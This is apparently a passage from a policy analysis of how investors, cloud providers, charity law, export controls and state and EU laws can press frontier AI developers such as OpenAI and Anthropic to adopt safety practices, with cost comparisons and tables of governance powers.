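State projects have also had deadly accidents. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a secret Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people, and the government blamed contaminated meat. In 1986 NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* after engineers warned that cold weather could damage its seals, and all seven crew members died. Each accident involved secrecy or schedule pressure, which an AGI project would also have.

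The US Navy's nuclear programme is the best example of state ownership combined with excellent safety. It has operated reactors on submarines and ships since the 1950s without a reactor accident. Its director serves for eight years, longer than most political appointees, and has authority over design, training and operation. However, the Navy understood its technology well and could test it. In civilian nuclear power, one agency both promoted and regulated the industry until Congress split those jobs in 1974. An AI project would also need to separate promotion from regulation.

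The cost depends on whether the government builds its own AI project, buys a company or seizes one. Buying 51% of OpenAI at its autumn valuation would cost about $640 billion, more than 13 times the annual NIH budget. Seizing the company would not avoid that cost, because the Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property. Sanders's share tax would avoid the purchase price, but companies would probably challenge it as an uncompensated taking.

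A golden share would be far cheaper. The government paid nothing for the one in U.S. Steel, because it could have used a foreign-investment law to stop the company's sale to Nippon Steel. An AI developer would have little reason to give the government a similar veto unless the government could block something the developer wanted.

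## Investors and cloud companies as private gatekeepers

A private gatekeeper is an investor, lender, insurer or cloud provider that can make its money or service depend on a developer's safety practices. Frontier developers need private finance and computing, but not federal grants. A month without computing could cost Anthropic a month's revenue, over nine times the $290 million assumed earlier for a year of outside safety reviews. Gatekeepers therefore have enough power to impose a fairly burdensome condition, but there is much less evidence that they want to.

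### Tools that could carry a safety condition

| Tool | How it could enforce a safety rule | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats and consent rights | An investor's director votes against a release, or the company needs the investor's consent | Founders with many willing investors can refuse to grant these rights |
| Staged funding | The next payment arrives only after a safety test | It stops working after the last payment |
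| Loan covenants, the promises in a loan contract | A breach raises the interest rate or lets the lender demand early repayment | Lenders mainly want to be repaid |
| Acceptable-use terms | A cloud provider suspends a customer that breaks them | The provider may not know what the customer is doing |
| Control over compute | A provider limits or delays access to chips | Developers can use several providers |
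| Insurance terms | An insurer demands precautions or refuses cover | A rich developer can go without insurance |

Anthropic's financiers already use some of these tools for commercial purposes. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion, of which $30 billion depends on milestones (Nolan, 2026). *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes the contracts that Anthropic filed before its share sale, under which Google can tie its funding to revenue targets and Amazon's funding depends on computing capacity.

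The chip company Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of Anthropic's debt in place of cash rent for chips. The debt carries 9% interest if issued in normal conditions and 13% if issued during a "Breach Period". On the full amount, the higher rate would cost Anthropic an extra $1.68 billion a year. A lender could set the same penalty for skipping an agreed safety test. Anthropic could then expect to save money by accepting the $290 million review if skipping it carried more than about a 17% chance of the penalty. But Broadcom earns more when its customers use more chips, so it has little reason to ask for a term that might slow them down.

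Cloud companies sometimes enforce their acceptable-use terms. Amazon suspended the social network Parler in January 2021 over posts encouraging violence, and the site was offline for about a month. In September 2025 Microsoft cut an Israeli military unit off from some services after reports that it was using them for mass surveillance of Palestinians.

Neither customer brought its provider much revenue, but OpenAI brings Microsoft a great deal. Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, according to Prior (2026), so suspending OpenAI for a month would put about $2 billion at risk. Corden (2026) reported an estimate that OpenAI accounted for around 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue.

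### What cloud investors obtained

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US competition and consumer protection law, studied three partnerships: Microsoft with OpenAI, Amazon with Anthropic, and Google with Anthropic. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on internal documents the companies supplied through September 2024.

In return for their investment, the cloud companies obtained ownership stakes or rights to profits, and a share of revenue. The developers also promised to spend billions of dollars on their investors' cloud services. At least one agreement let the cloud company's leaders advise the developer, and at least one gave the cloud company advance notice of important decisions. Microsoft had a non-voting observer at OpenAI's board meetings until July 2024.

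In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. A cloud investor can therefore gain some control over when a model is released. This restriction was meant to keep the partner's customers from waiting, but a similar one could delay a release until outside testers had finished.

The FTC also quotes a cloud company's internal reasoning that it could resell the computing capacity or use it itself if the AI developer defaulted. Having these alternatives makes a threat to withdraw service more credible while computing capacity is scarce.

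Safety appears only once in the FTC's account of control rights, in a company spokesperson's promise of regular meetings on matters including "safety and security". Such limited coverage is weak evidence that the contracts had no safety terms, because the FTC was studying competition and redacted much of the detail. The unredacted text there does not mention the safety board that Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly.

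### Microsoft's rights over OpenAI

OpenAI reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation in October 2025, and the two companies rewrote their agreement. (The attorneys general of Delaware and California negotiated separate safety commitments from OpenAI.)

| | Before October 2025 | Under the October 2025 terms |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's financial interest | A share of profits up to a cap | About 27% of the company |
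| Rights to OpenAI's models | Excluded AGI | Through 2032, including models built after AGI |
| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI's board | OpenAI declares it and an independent expert panel verifies it |
| Cloud computing | Exclusive supplier until January 2025, then a right of first refusal on new capacity | No right of first refusal, but OpenAI must buy another $250 billion of services |
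| Microsoft's own work on AGI | Restricted | Allowed |

The original AGI exclusion protected OpenAI's nonprofit mission from its largest investor by letting the board withhold the most powerful systems from Microsoft. The new terms give Microsoft access to those systems, subject to "appropriate safety guardrails". The expert panel's finding affects the companies' commercial rights but does not determine whether a model is safe to release.

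The Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of Microsoft and OpenAI, was closer to the biosafety model because it was supposed to approve OpenAI's most capable models before either company deployed them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an early version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's prior approval. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, described the lapse to *The New York Times* in June 2024. Microsoft at first denied that the test had used an OpenAI model, but later confirmed that it had and said the board had approved the test afterwards.

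The rule had no obvious penalty, and Microsoft, the investor, was the one that broke it. OpenAI could hardly punish Microsoft by cutting ties, because Microsoft was its only cloud supplier. One lapse does not prove that the joint safety board was useless, since it may have improved other releases. The companies' summary of the October 2025 terms did not mention the board.

Microsoft's hold on OpenAI has since weakened further. *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* (Sweezy, 2026) describes revised terms that free Microsoft to compete directly with OpenAI. In July, Microsoft also gave up exclusive access to OpenAI's models and products, according to *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026).

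### How investors helped bring back Sam Altman

OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Microsoft had committed $13 billion to OpenAI but had no vote on the board and learned of the decision only shortly before the public did. Altman returned as chief executive within five days.

Investors could not overrule the board, but they had considerable financial leverage over OpenAI. Thrive Capital was about to lead a purchase of employees' shares that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and Altman's dismissal put the deal in doubt. Much of Microsoft's investment consisted of cloud credits that OpenAI had not yet used. Over the weekend, Thrive, Microsoft and other investors pressed for Altman's return.

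Microsoft then offered Altman a job leading a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him, and said that Microsoft had promised them all jobs. Microsoft also had rights to OpenAI's technology. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that week that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation", according to the FTC report. On November 21, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return with a mostly new board.

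The employees' threat was probably decisive, but it would have been much weaker if Microsoft had not offered them jobs. The episode shows that financiers can have great power over a developer even without votes, and in this case they used it to restore a chief executive whom a board with a safety mission had removed.

It is unclear, though, whether the dispute over Altman's dismissal was a contest between safety and profit. A law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that a breakdown of trust, not concern about product safety, had led to the dismissal. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted to remove Altman, later said he had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. An investor could reasonably have wanted him back because it expected OpenAI to collapse without him.

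### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave control over most of its board to people with no financial stake in the company. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, describes the division of ownership and control as follows.

| Holder | Voting rights |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors |
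| The seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| Public shareholders, and others with ordinary shares | The remaining 49.9% |
| Strategic partners with non-voting shares, including Amazon and Google | Generally none |
| Employees with a special class of shares | Votes on certain limited matters |

After the share sale, Amazon would own about 14.7% of Anthropic and Google 13.7%, according to projections in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*. Together they would own more than a quarter of the company but have no ordinary vote. Before the sale, investors with preferred shares elected one of the seven directors (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Under the new structure, the trust and the founders can together choose the whole board.

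The trustees would have to learn about a dangerous release before they could stop it. They could then advise their chosen directors to oppose it, or replace them if they refused. Those directors would then have to order managers to stop. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the filing denies the trust any authority over daily management or strategy. According to loops, Anthropic must notify the trust before certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else.

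This process could be slow, and it depends on the trustees filling the board seats assigned to the trust. The trust is supposed to control a majority of the board, but it lost that majority when one of its directors resigned in May 2026, and it had not replaced him by early October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, and chief executive Dario Amodei could break most ties.

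The trust also had an empty seat in late October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, listed the four trustees as a health charity executive, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a Harvard physicist. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, judged that the trust looked more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety, and that the founders and employees could together overrule it. The trust's influence should grow if the founders leave, because their special share lapses once their joint company has had fewer than three of the seven founders for 90 days.

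Anthropic's structure protects safety decisions from investors but does not give investors a way to demand more safety. One small exception is that Delaware law requires directors of a public benefit corporation to balance profit against the company's stated purpose and the interests of people it affects. Holders of at least $2 million of a listed company's shares can sue to enforce that duty, but courts give directors wide discretion.

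Investors accepted these limits. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's public-benefit duties. The November sale still set a record, and the shares rose on their first day of trading (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). Founders who can raise that much money while giving up so little control do not need to accept an investor's safety conditions.

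### Cloud providers as record keepers and enforcers

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, March 2024) proposed that the law should make compute providers help regulate frontier AI. Governments already make banks check their customers' identities, keep records and block illicit payments. Cloud companies could similarly protect models from theft, keep records of large users, verify what those users report and restrict computing access for those who break the rules.

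Suppose a developer rents 50,000 chips from a cloud company for three months. The company already knows from its billing records who the customer is and how much computing the customer has used. It can also tell that the customer is probably training a model. If the law required developers to report large training runs, the company could compare its records with the developer's report. A regulator could then order the company to suspend service to a developer that had reported nothing.

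The provider could not tell from this information what data the developer used or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. Finding out would currently require access to the developer's code and data. Heim and colleagues hope that "confidential computing" will eventually let developers prove such facts without revealing trade secrets.

The proposal also has to cover companies that supply their own computing, such as Google. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape the rules by treating its AI laboratory as an internal user. But checking one's own laboratory is very different from checking a customer, and the regulator would need independent access to the records. Developers could also move to countries with looser rules unless other governments joined.

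The United States has adopted little of this. Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 called for cloud companies to identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in January 2024 but had not finalized it when President Trump revoked the order a year later. The department's May 2025 guidance on when renting out advanced chips could violate export controls deals mainly with foreign military uses.

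California's legislature went further in 2024 with SB 1047, which would have required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who might be training a frontier model and to be able to shut down those customers' computing. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, and the law he signed the next year did not include those duties.

### Shareholder votes and insurance

Shareholders of large public technology companies can propose resolutions, but most resolutions are only advisory. In December 2023, about 21% of votes at Microsoft supported a request for a report on AI and misinformation. In February 2024, a request for Apple to disclose more about its use of AI won 37.5% of votes. Such votes can embarrass managers into publishing more information, but neither resolution would have stopped a product.

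Founders' special shares also limit the effect. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, and Google's founders hold a narrow majority at its parent company, Alphabet. Anthropic warns in its filing that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of a vote. In November 2025 the federal securities regulator announced that its staff would mostly stop reviewing companies' decisions to leave proposals off the ballot that season, which made it easier for companies to exclude them.

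Insurers have a better reason to care about accidents, because they pay for them. US law requires nuclear power companies to carry insurance, and the insurers' engineers inspect the plants. An AI insurer could similarly require outside tests and charge more if a model performed badly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, links a safety standard and regular testing to insurance for businesses that use AI agents.

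Other insurers have avoided covering AI. Standard wording introduced in January 2026 lets American insurers exclude generative AI harms from general business policies. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy disputed the figure. OpenAI now earns that much in about two days, so the threat of losing the policy would give it little reason to delay a major model. Insurers would have more influence if a law required much larger cover, or if lenders refused to finance an uninsured developer.

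### Why a gatekeeper may prefer speed

The case against relying on private gatekeepers rests on three premises.

1. They profit when developers move quickly.
2. They compete with one another, so a developer can leave a strict gatekeeper for a lenient one.
3. Many of them build rival models, which makes them unsuitable judges of a competitor's safety.

The contracts support the premise about profit. Google's funding of Anthropic depends partly on Anthropic's revenue, and cloud companies earn money whenever a customer runs a model. About 44% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, according to EconoTimes, and the cloud companies take a fee on those sales.

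Investors can also lose no more than their stake, however much harm a model does to others. Google's stake in Anthropic was worth about $135 billion at the June valuation that Nolan used. Suppose a hurried release would add $3 billion to the stake's value but carry a 1% chance of a disaster that made Anthropic worthless and did $5 trillion of damage to others. Google's expected loss on the stake would be $1.35 billion, so the release would look profitable to Google even though the expected damage to everyone else would be $50 billion.

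Competition among gatekeepers has grown. OpenAI once relied on Microsoft alone and now buys computing from several companies, while Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Switching providers is harder in the short run, because moving a model between different kinds of chip takes work and spare capacity is scarce.

It would also be weaker if one company financed several developers. Amazon completed a $50 billion investment in OpenAI and holds roughly 5% of the company, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. It also holds a much larger share of Anthropic. Amazon could ask both developers for the same safety test, so neither would lose customers to the other by accepting. But a joint slowdown arranged by a shared investor could look like an illegal agreement to restrict competition.

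The conflict of interest is clearest when a cloud company has rival models of its own. Google has Gemini, Microsoft now trains its own frontier models, and Amazon sells its Nova models. In its filing, as quoted by EconoTimes, Anthropic describes the three companies as "our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors". If Google cut off Anthropic's computing over a safety concern, Anthropic could plausibly accuse it of sabotage. An independent tester could decide whether the concern was justified, and the cloud company would only carry out the decision.

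Defenders of private gatekeepers can reply that lawsuits, bad publicity or long-term losses would change the gatekeepers' interests. Liability is the most promising of these, but courts do not usually make shareholders or lenders pay for harm that a company causes. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes using developers' own fear of lawsuits. Developers that chose oversight by a government-authorized private body would get legal protection from certain lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models. That protection could be worth more to a frontier developer than any research grant. But these private bodies would compete for developers' business, so they might become lenient too. Ball therefore wants government to supervise them.

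Reputational pressure on a cloud company works best when a customer's breach is public and dropping the customer would cost the company little, as with Parler. It is less reliable when the evidence of danger is confidential and suspending the customer would cost $2 billion a month.

The argument from long holdings is strongest for pension funds and other investors that hold small stakes in many companies. In the hurried-release example, Anthropic's value would rise by about $21 billion. A fund that owned 1% of Anthropic would gain $214 million, with an expected loss of $97 million on those shares. If 1% of the wider damage fell on its other investments, it would expect to lose another $500 million. The fund would want Anthropic to wait, but a 1% stake would give it little power to make Anthropic do so.

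### What happened when banks tried something similar

Banks have run a voluntary system of this kind since 2003, when ten of them launched the Equator Principles. The Principles apply mainly to project finance, in which lenders expect repayment from the income of a single project, such as a dam or a mine. Banks sort projects by their likely harm to people and the environment. For the riskiest projects, the borrower has to assess the harm, consult affected communities and write a plan to reduce it, and an independent expert reviews the work. The loan contract requires the borrower to follow the plan, so a borrower that ignores it can be in breach of contract.

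More than 100 institutions have joined. Contreras, Bos and Kleimeier found in 2019 that banks were more likely to join if they had previously lent alongside members, which suggests that large lenders can spread a standard through shared loans. There is less evidence that membership improves projects. Scholtens and Dam found in 2007 that member banks had stronger social and environmental policies than other banks, but banks that already had such policies may have been more willing to join.

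The Dakota Access oil pipeline showed the system's limits. Most of the 17 banks that financed it were members, yet the Standing Rock Sioux Tribe objected that the developers had not consulted it properly. Protests in 2016 led a few banks to sell their shares of the loan, but the developers finished the pipeline in 2017. The members later tightened their rules for projects in rich countries, where complying with national law had mostly been enough.

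A loan for an AI data centre is the nearest equivalent, because the building cannot move and the lender can set terms before construction. A group of banks could require the data centre's operator to rent only to developers that allow outside testing and report serious incidents. The banks would still need a standard to enforce. The Equator Principles are based on standards from the World Bank's private lending arm, which had long experience of dams and mines, but there is no agreed test for whether a frontier model is safe.

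Members can also leave the Equator Principles. JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo withdrew in early 2024 and could still finance projects. By contrast, a university that withdrew from the NIH Guidelines would lose its NIH funding for recombinant research.

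## Powers over AI developers that need no grant

Governments can also give AI developers orders, whether or not those developers take public money. In biology, the Select Agent Program binds any laboratory that holds a listed pathogen. The argument's fifth premise, that nothing else gives government leverage comparable to a grant's, depends largely on whether similar powers exist for AI.

A developer cannot avoid a law by turning down funding, so only the second step of the earlier model applies, which is whether the expected penalty (p × L) exceeds the cost of complying (C).

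### The voluntary framework of June 2026

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting developers to let the government examine their most capable models before release. He had pulled an earlier version on May 21, reportedly because he feared it would hold American companies back in competition with Chinese ones, according to Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026). The signed text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), asks for up to 30 days' access, down from up to 90 in the earlier version.

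A developer first asks the government whether its new model is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and similar tasks. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners.

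The order disclaims any mandatory licensing and gives no one rights they can enforce in court. The legal website Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have required permits without a statute, and the order cites none. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warned that the framework would leave gaps if major developers declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to find the risks. Because the framework focuses on cyber capabilities, it might also never cover a model that was poor at hacking but good at designing pathogens.

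### How the Commerce Department withdrew two models

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected cybersecurity partners. On June 12 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

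The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence for a particular kind of transaction. Such letters take effect at once, without public comment. Commerce had often used them to restrict chip sales to China, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

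In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) recounts the government's case as presented by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. According to Sacks, a trusted partner (reportedly Amazon) had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when Anthropic refused. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible, later told a House committee that the government had based the decision on its own evaluation of the risks and had not needed other departments to review it (S&P Global, 2026).

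Anthropic disputed the danger. In one case the technique had produced code for exploiting a software flaw, but every other model the company tested could do the same, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5 (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, though outsiders who have the report could repeat the test. Commerce has not published evidence that would settle the dispute.

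On June 26 Commerce let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic meanwhile trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but flagged harmless coding requests more often. Commerce lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day.

In return, according to DW, Anthropic had to promise to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments. This arrangement resembles a funding condition, except that the government can withdraw permission to sell a product instead of withdrawing a grant.

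That is a much larger threat to a frontier developer. Suppose losing a leading model cut Anthropic's revenue to 10% below its rate in the first half of 2026. In 33 days without the model, Anthropic would lose more than the $290 million assumed for a year of outside safety reviews.

### Is using a model an export?

US rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. But the technology has to be "released" to them, and someone who asks Claude a question receives an answer, not the weights or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Commerce has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter itself covered foreigners from every country.

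The government could reply that a rival can use enough of a model's answers to train a copy. Rozenshtein suggests another argument, that some answers, such as information needed to develop cyberattack tools, are themselves controlled technology. That argument supports blocking dangerous answers better than it supports barring every foreigner from asking the model anything. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted existing law covered it.

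No court has resolved the question in this case. A customer, Legion LegalTech, asked a federal court to cancel the order (The Next Web, 2026), but dropped its suit after access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The 2018 export control statute exempts Commerce's decisions from the usual court review of agency action. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but that is harder to show than that officials reasoned badly.

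Export controls also work best while the developer keeps the model on its own servers. Once the developer publishes the weights, nobody can recall every copy. In *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, Thorlin (2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

### OpenAI's limited release and licensing in practice

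Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI did not think this process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026). On July 8 the administration cleared the model for a broad launch.

Conner (2026) called the result a "de facto" licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an October article for the legal publication Lawfare. His longer piece for the Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, argues that the steps together let the president decide when companies may release new models, though no single step created such a system. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank, reached a similar view in *What Should Be Done* (2026).

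Kessler's testimony supports this reading. He called the June order the current framework but added that companies now know Commerce has "tools at our disposal" if they do not follow it. It is less clear how much the threat influenced OpenAI, which was already discussing its plans with the government.

A normal licensing system also has published standards, deadlines and a way to appeal. The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August but kept it secret. The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for information about it (Allen 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as an open question, and in early November The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about it. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*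 proposes publishing the thresholds that trigger a review while keeping the tests themselves classified.

Secrecy makes the rules less useful for safety, because a developer cannot prepare for a standard it has not seen. Cooperating with the government may not protect a developer from losing its model. CEPA, a think tank, objected that the government had reviewed and cleared Anthropic's model before launch, then disabled it anyway. That weakens developers' incentive to comply, just as grantees have less reason to follow the rules when their grants can end for reasons unrelated to compliance.

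### The conditions OpenAI accepted under charity law

OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit based in California. State attorneys general supervise charities to make sure that their assets serve their stated purpose, so those of both states could have challenged OpenAI's plan to reorganize its business. In October 2025 they agreed not to, on conditions that included these:

- The nonprofit keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors.
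- On safety and security questions, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits.
- The nonprofit's safety and security committee can order precautions, including stopping a model's release.
- OpenAI must give Delaware's attorney general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

The attorneys general had strong leverage because some of OpenAI's funding depended on its reorganization. A funding round of up to $40 billion, led by the Japanese investor SoftBank, could have shrunk to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganized by the end of 2025. The $20 billion at stake was almost 70 times the assumed yearly cost of outside safety reviews.

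OpenAI's committee is the closest AI counterpart to an institutional biosafety committee, since public officials made its continued role a condition and it can stop work that others at the company want to do. But no detailed public rules define which models are too dangerous. The lever also depends on OpenAI having started as a charity. Anthropic started as a public benefit corporation and Google as an ordinary company, so neither had charitable assets for an attorney general to protect. A new developer can avoid the same conditions by not starting as a charity.

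### What state and European laws require

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act apply to developers regardless of who finances them.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strictest duties apply to | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with over 10^26 operations | Much the same developers | Models posing "systemic risk", presumed above 10^25 operations |
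| Main duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, and assess catastrophic risks from internal use | Publish and follow a safety framework | Test models, reduce serious risks and protect against theft |
| Reporting serious incidents | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
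| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

SB 53 lets developers write their own safety frameworks but can penalize those who don't follow them. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI disputed this, and no fine appears to have followed. New York's law is not yet in force. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers only since August 2026 and does not appear to have done so.

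Anthropic takes in $1 million in revenue about every 16 minutes, so a single SB 53 fine would not make it accept a costly precaution. The European fine is more serious because 3% of a year's revenue would be $980 million at the company's pace in the first half of 2026. Even so, avoiding that fine would justify spending $290 million only if the chance of paying it was above 30%. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market, which could cost far more.

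All three laws use training compute to decide which models deserve the most attention. Belfield explains that governments do this because they often learn only after training what a model can do. The method may miss a dangerous model that takes unusually little compute to train.

### A funding condition aimed at the states

In December 2025 President Trump tried to use federal money against state AI laws. In his order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, he told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allowed, withhold some broadband money from states that had them. The money came from a $42 billion programme to extend internet access, and about half of the $42 billion remained after states had planned their networks. He also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants.

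This funding condition targets regulators instead of developers. If it worked, a state would drop its safety rules for privately financed companies to keep public money.

The condition on broadband funding has a doubtful legal basis, especially under the *Dole* tests, which require clear notice and a link to the purpose of the spending. The 2021 law that created the broadband programme doesn't mention AI regulation, and in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposal linking broadband money to a pause on state AI laws. States would have more trouble proving coercion, because even California's total allocation was about $1.9 billion, under 1% of its annual budget, so the state could afford to refuse. No court appears to have ruled on the condition. Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* treats the December order as an attempt to override state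 AI laws, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order alone.

### Do these powers make up for the missing grant?

Events in June 2026 are the best evidence that government does not need a funding lever. Anthropic had not given in even when the Pentagon threatened to designate it a supply-chain risk, but it obeyed the Commerce letter within hours. In under three weeks the government obtained a new safeguard and promises about future models, without paying anything.

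The same events show how crude the power is. Commerce wanted to keep a dangerous capability from foreign users, but Americans lost access too. Rozenshtein points out that barring foreign employees from a model could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix it. The letter also arrived after the release, whereas NIH's rules apply before an experiment starts and throughout it. Export controls would do little about a careless experiment by a developer's American staff on an unreleased model.

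Funding conditions can be crude and arbitrary too, as the freeze on Harvard's grants showed. But in biology, the threat of losing money backs detailed, published rules. The new AI laws have rules but small or untested penalties, while export controls have a severe penalty but no published rules. A statute could combine published rules with a severe penalty, and War on the Rocks proposes that Congress create an evaluator and a narrow emergency power, with written findings, time limits and court review.

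Belfield suggests a condition that would apply earlier, before training. Developers would have to accept oversight to accumulate the many advanced chips that a frontier model needs. They would have to notify regulators of large training runs and, later, get approval for them, much as some dangerous biology experiments need approval in advance. Government could withhold chips as it can withhold a grant, but developers would buy the chips with their own money.

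The fifth premise is false if "a comparable hold" means the power to stop a product or extract promises from a developer, but closer to the truth if it means steady supervision of everyday laboratory work. SB 53 and the EU AI Act have begun to provide some of that supervision, but a law that lets developers choose most of their own precautions gives officials much less control than NIH has over containment.

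| Power | Does it need consent? | Whom it covers | How fast it can change | How a court can check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH funding condition | Yes, the institution accepts the money | Funded institutions, including their privately funded recombinant research | Months or years | Recipients can challenge missing authority, unclear terms, limits on speech or retaliation |
| Voluntary framework of 2026 | Formally yes, under the threat of export controls | Developers of models above a secret cyber threshold | Whenever officials choose | Very little, since the order creates no enforceable rights |
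| Export control letter | No | The company that receives it | Within hours | Mainly claims that officials exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution |
| Attorneys general's conditions | Yes, OpenAI wanted to reorganize | OpenAI only | By negotiation or lawsuit | Courts can decide whether OpenAI broke charity law or its commitments |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | No | Large frontier developers | Major changes need new legislation | Developers can contest penalties and challenge the laws |
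| EU AI Act | No, but a developer can stay out of the EU market | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU | Years for the law, months for guidance | EU courts can review fines and other Commission decisions |
| Broadband condition | Yes, the state accepts the money | State governments, not developers | Months | States can argue that Congress never authorized it or that it fails the *Dole* tests |
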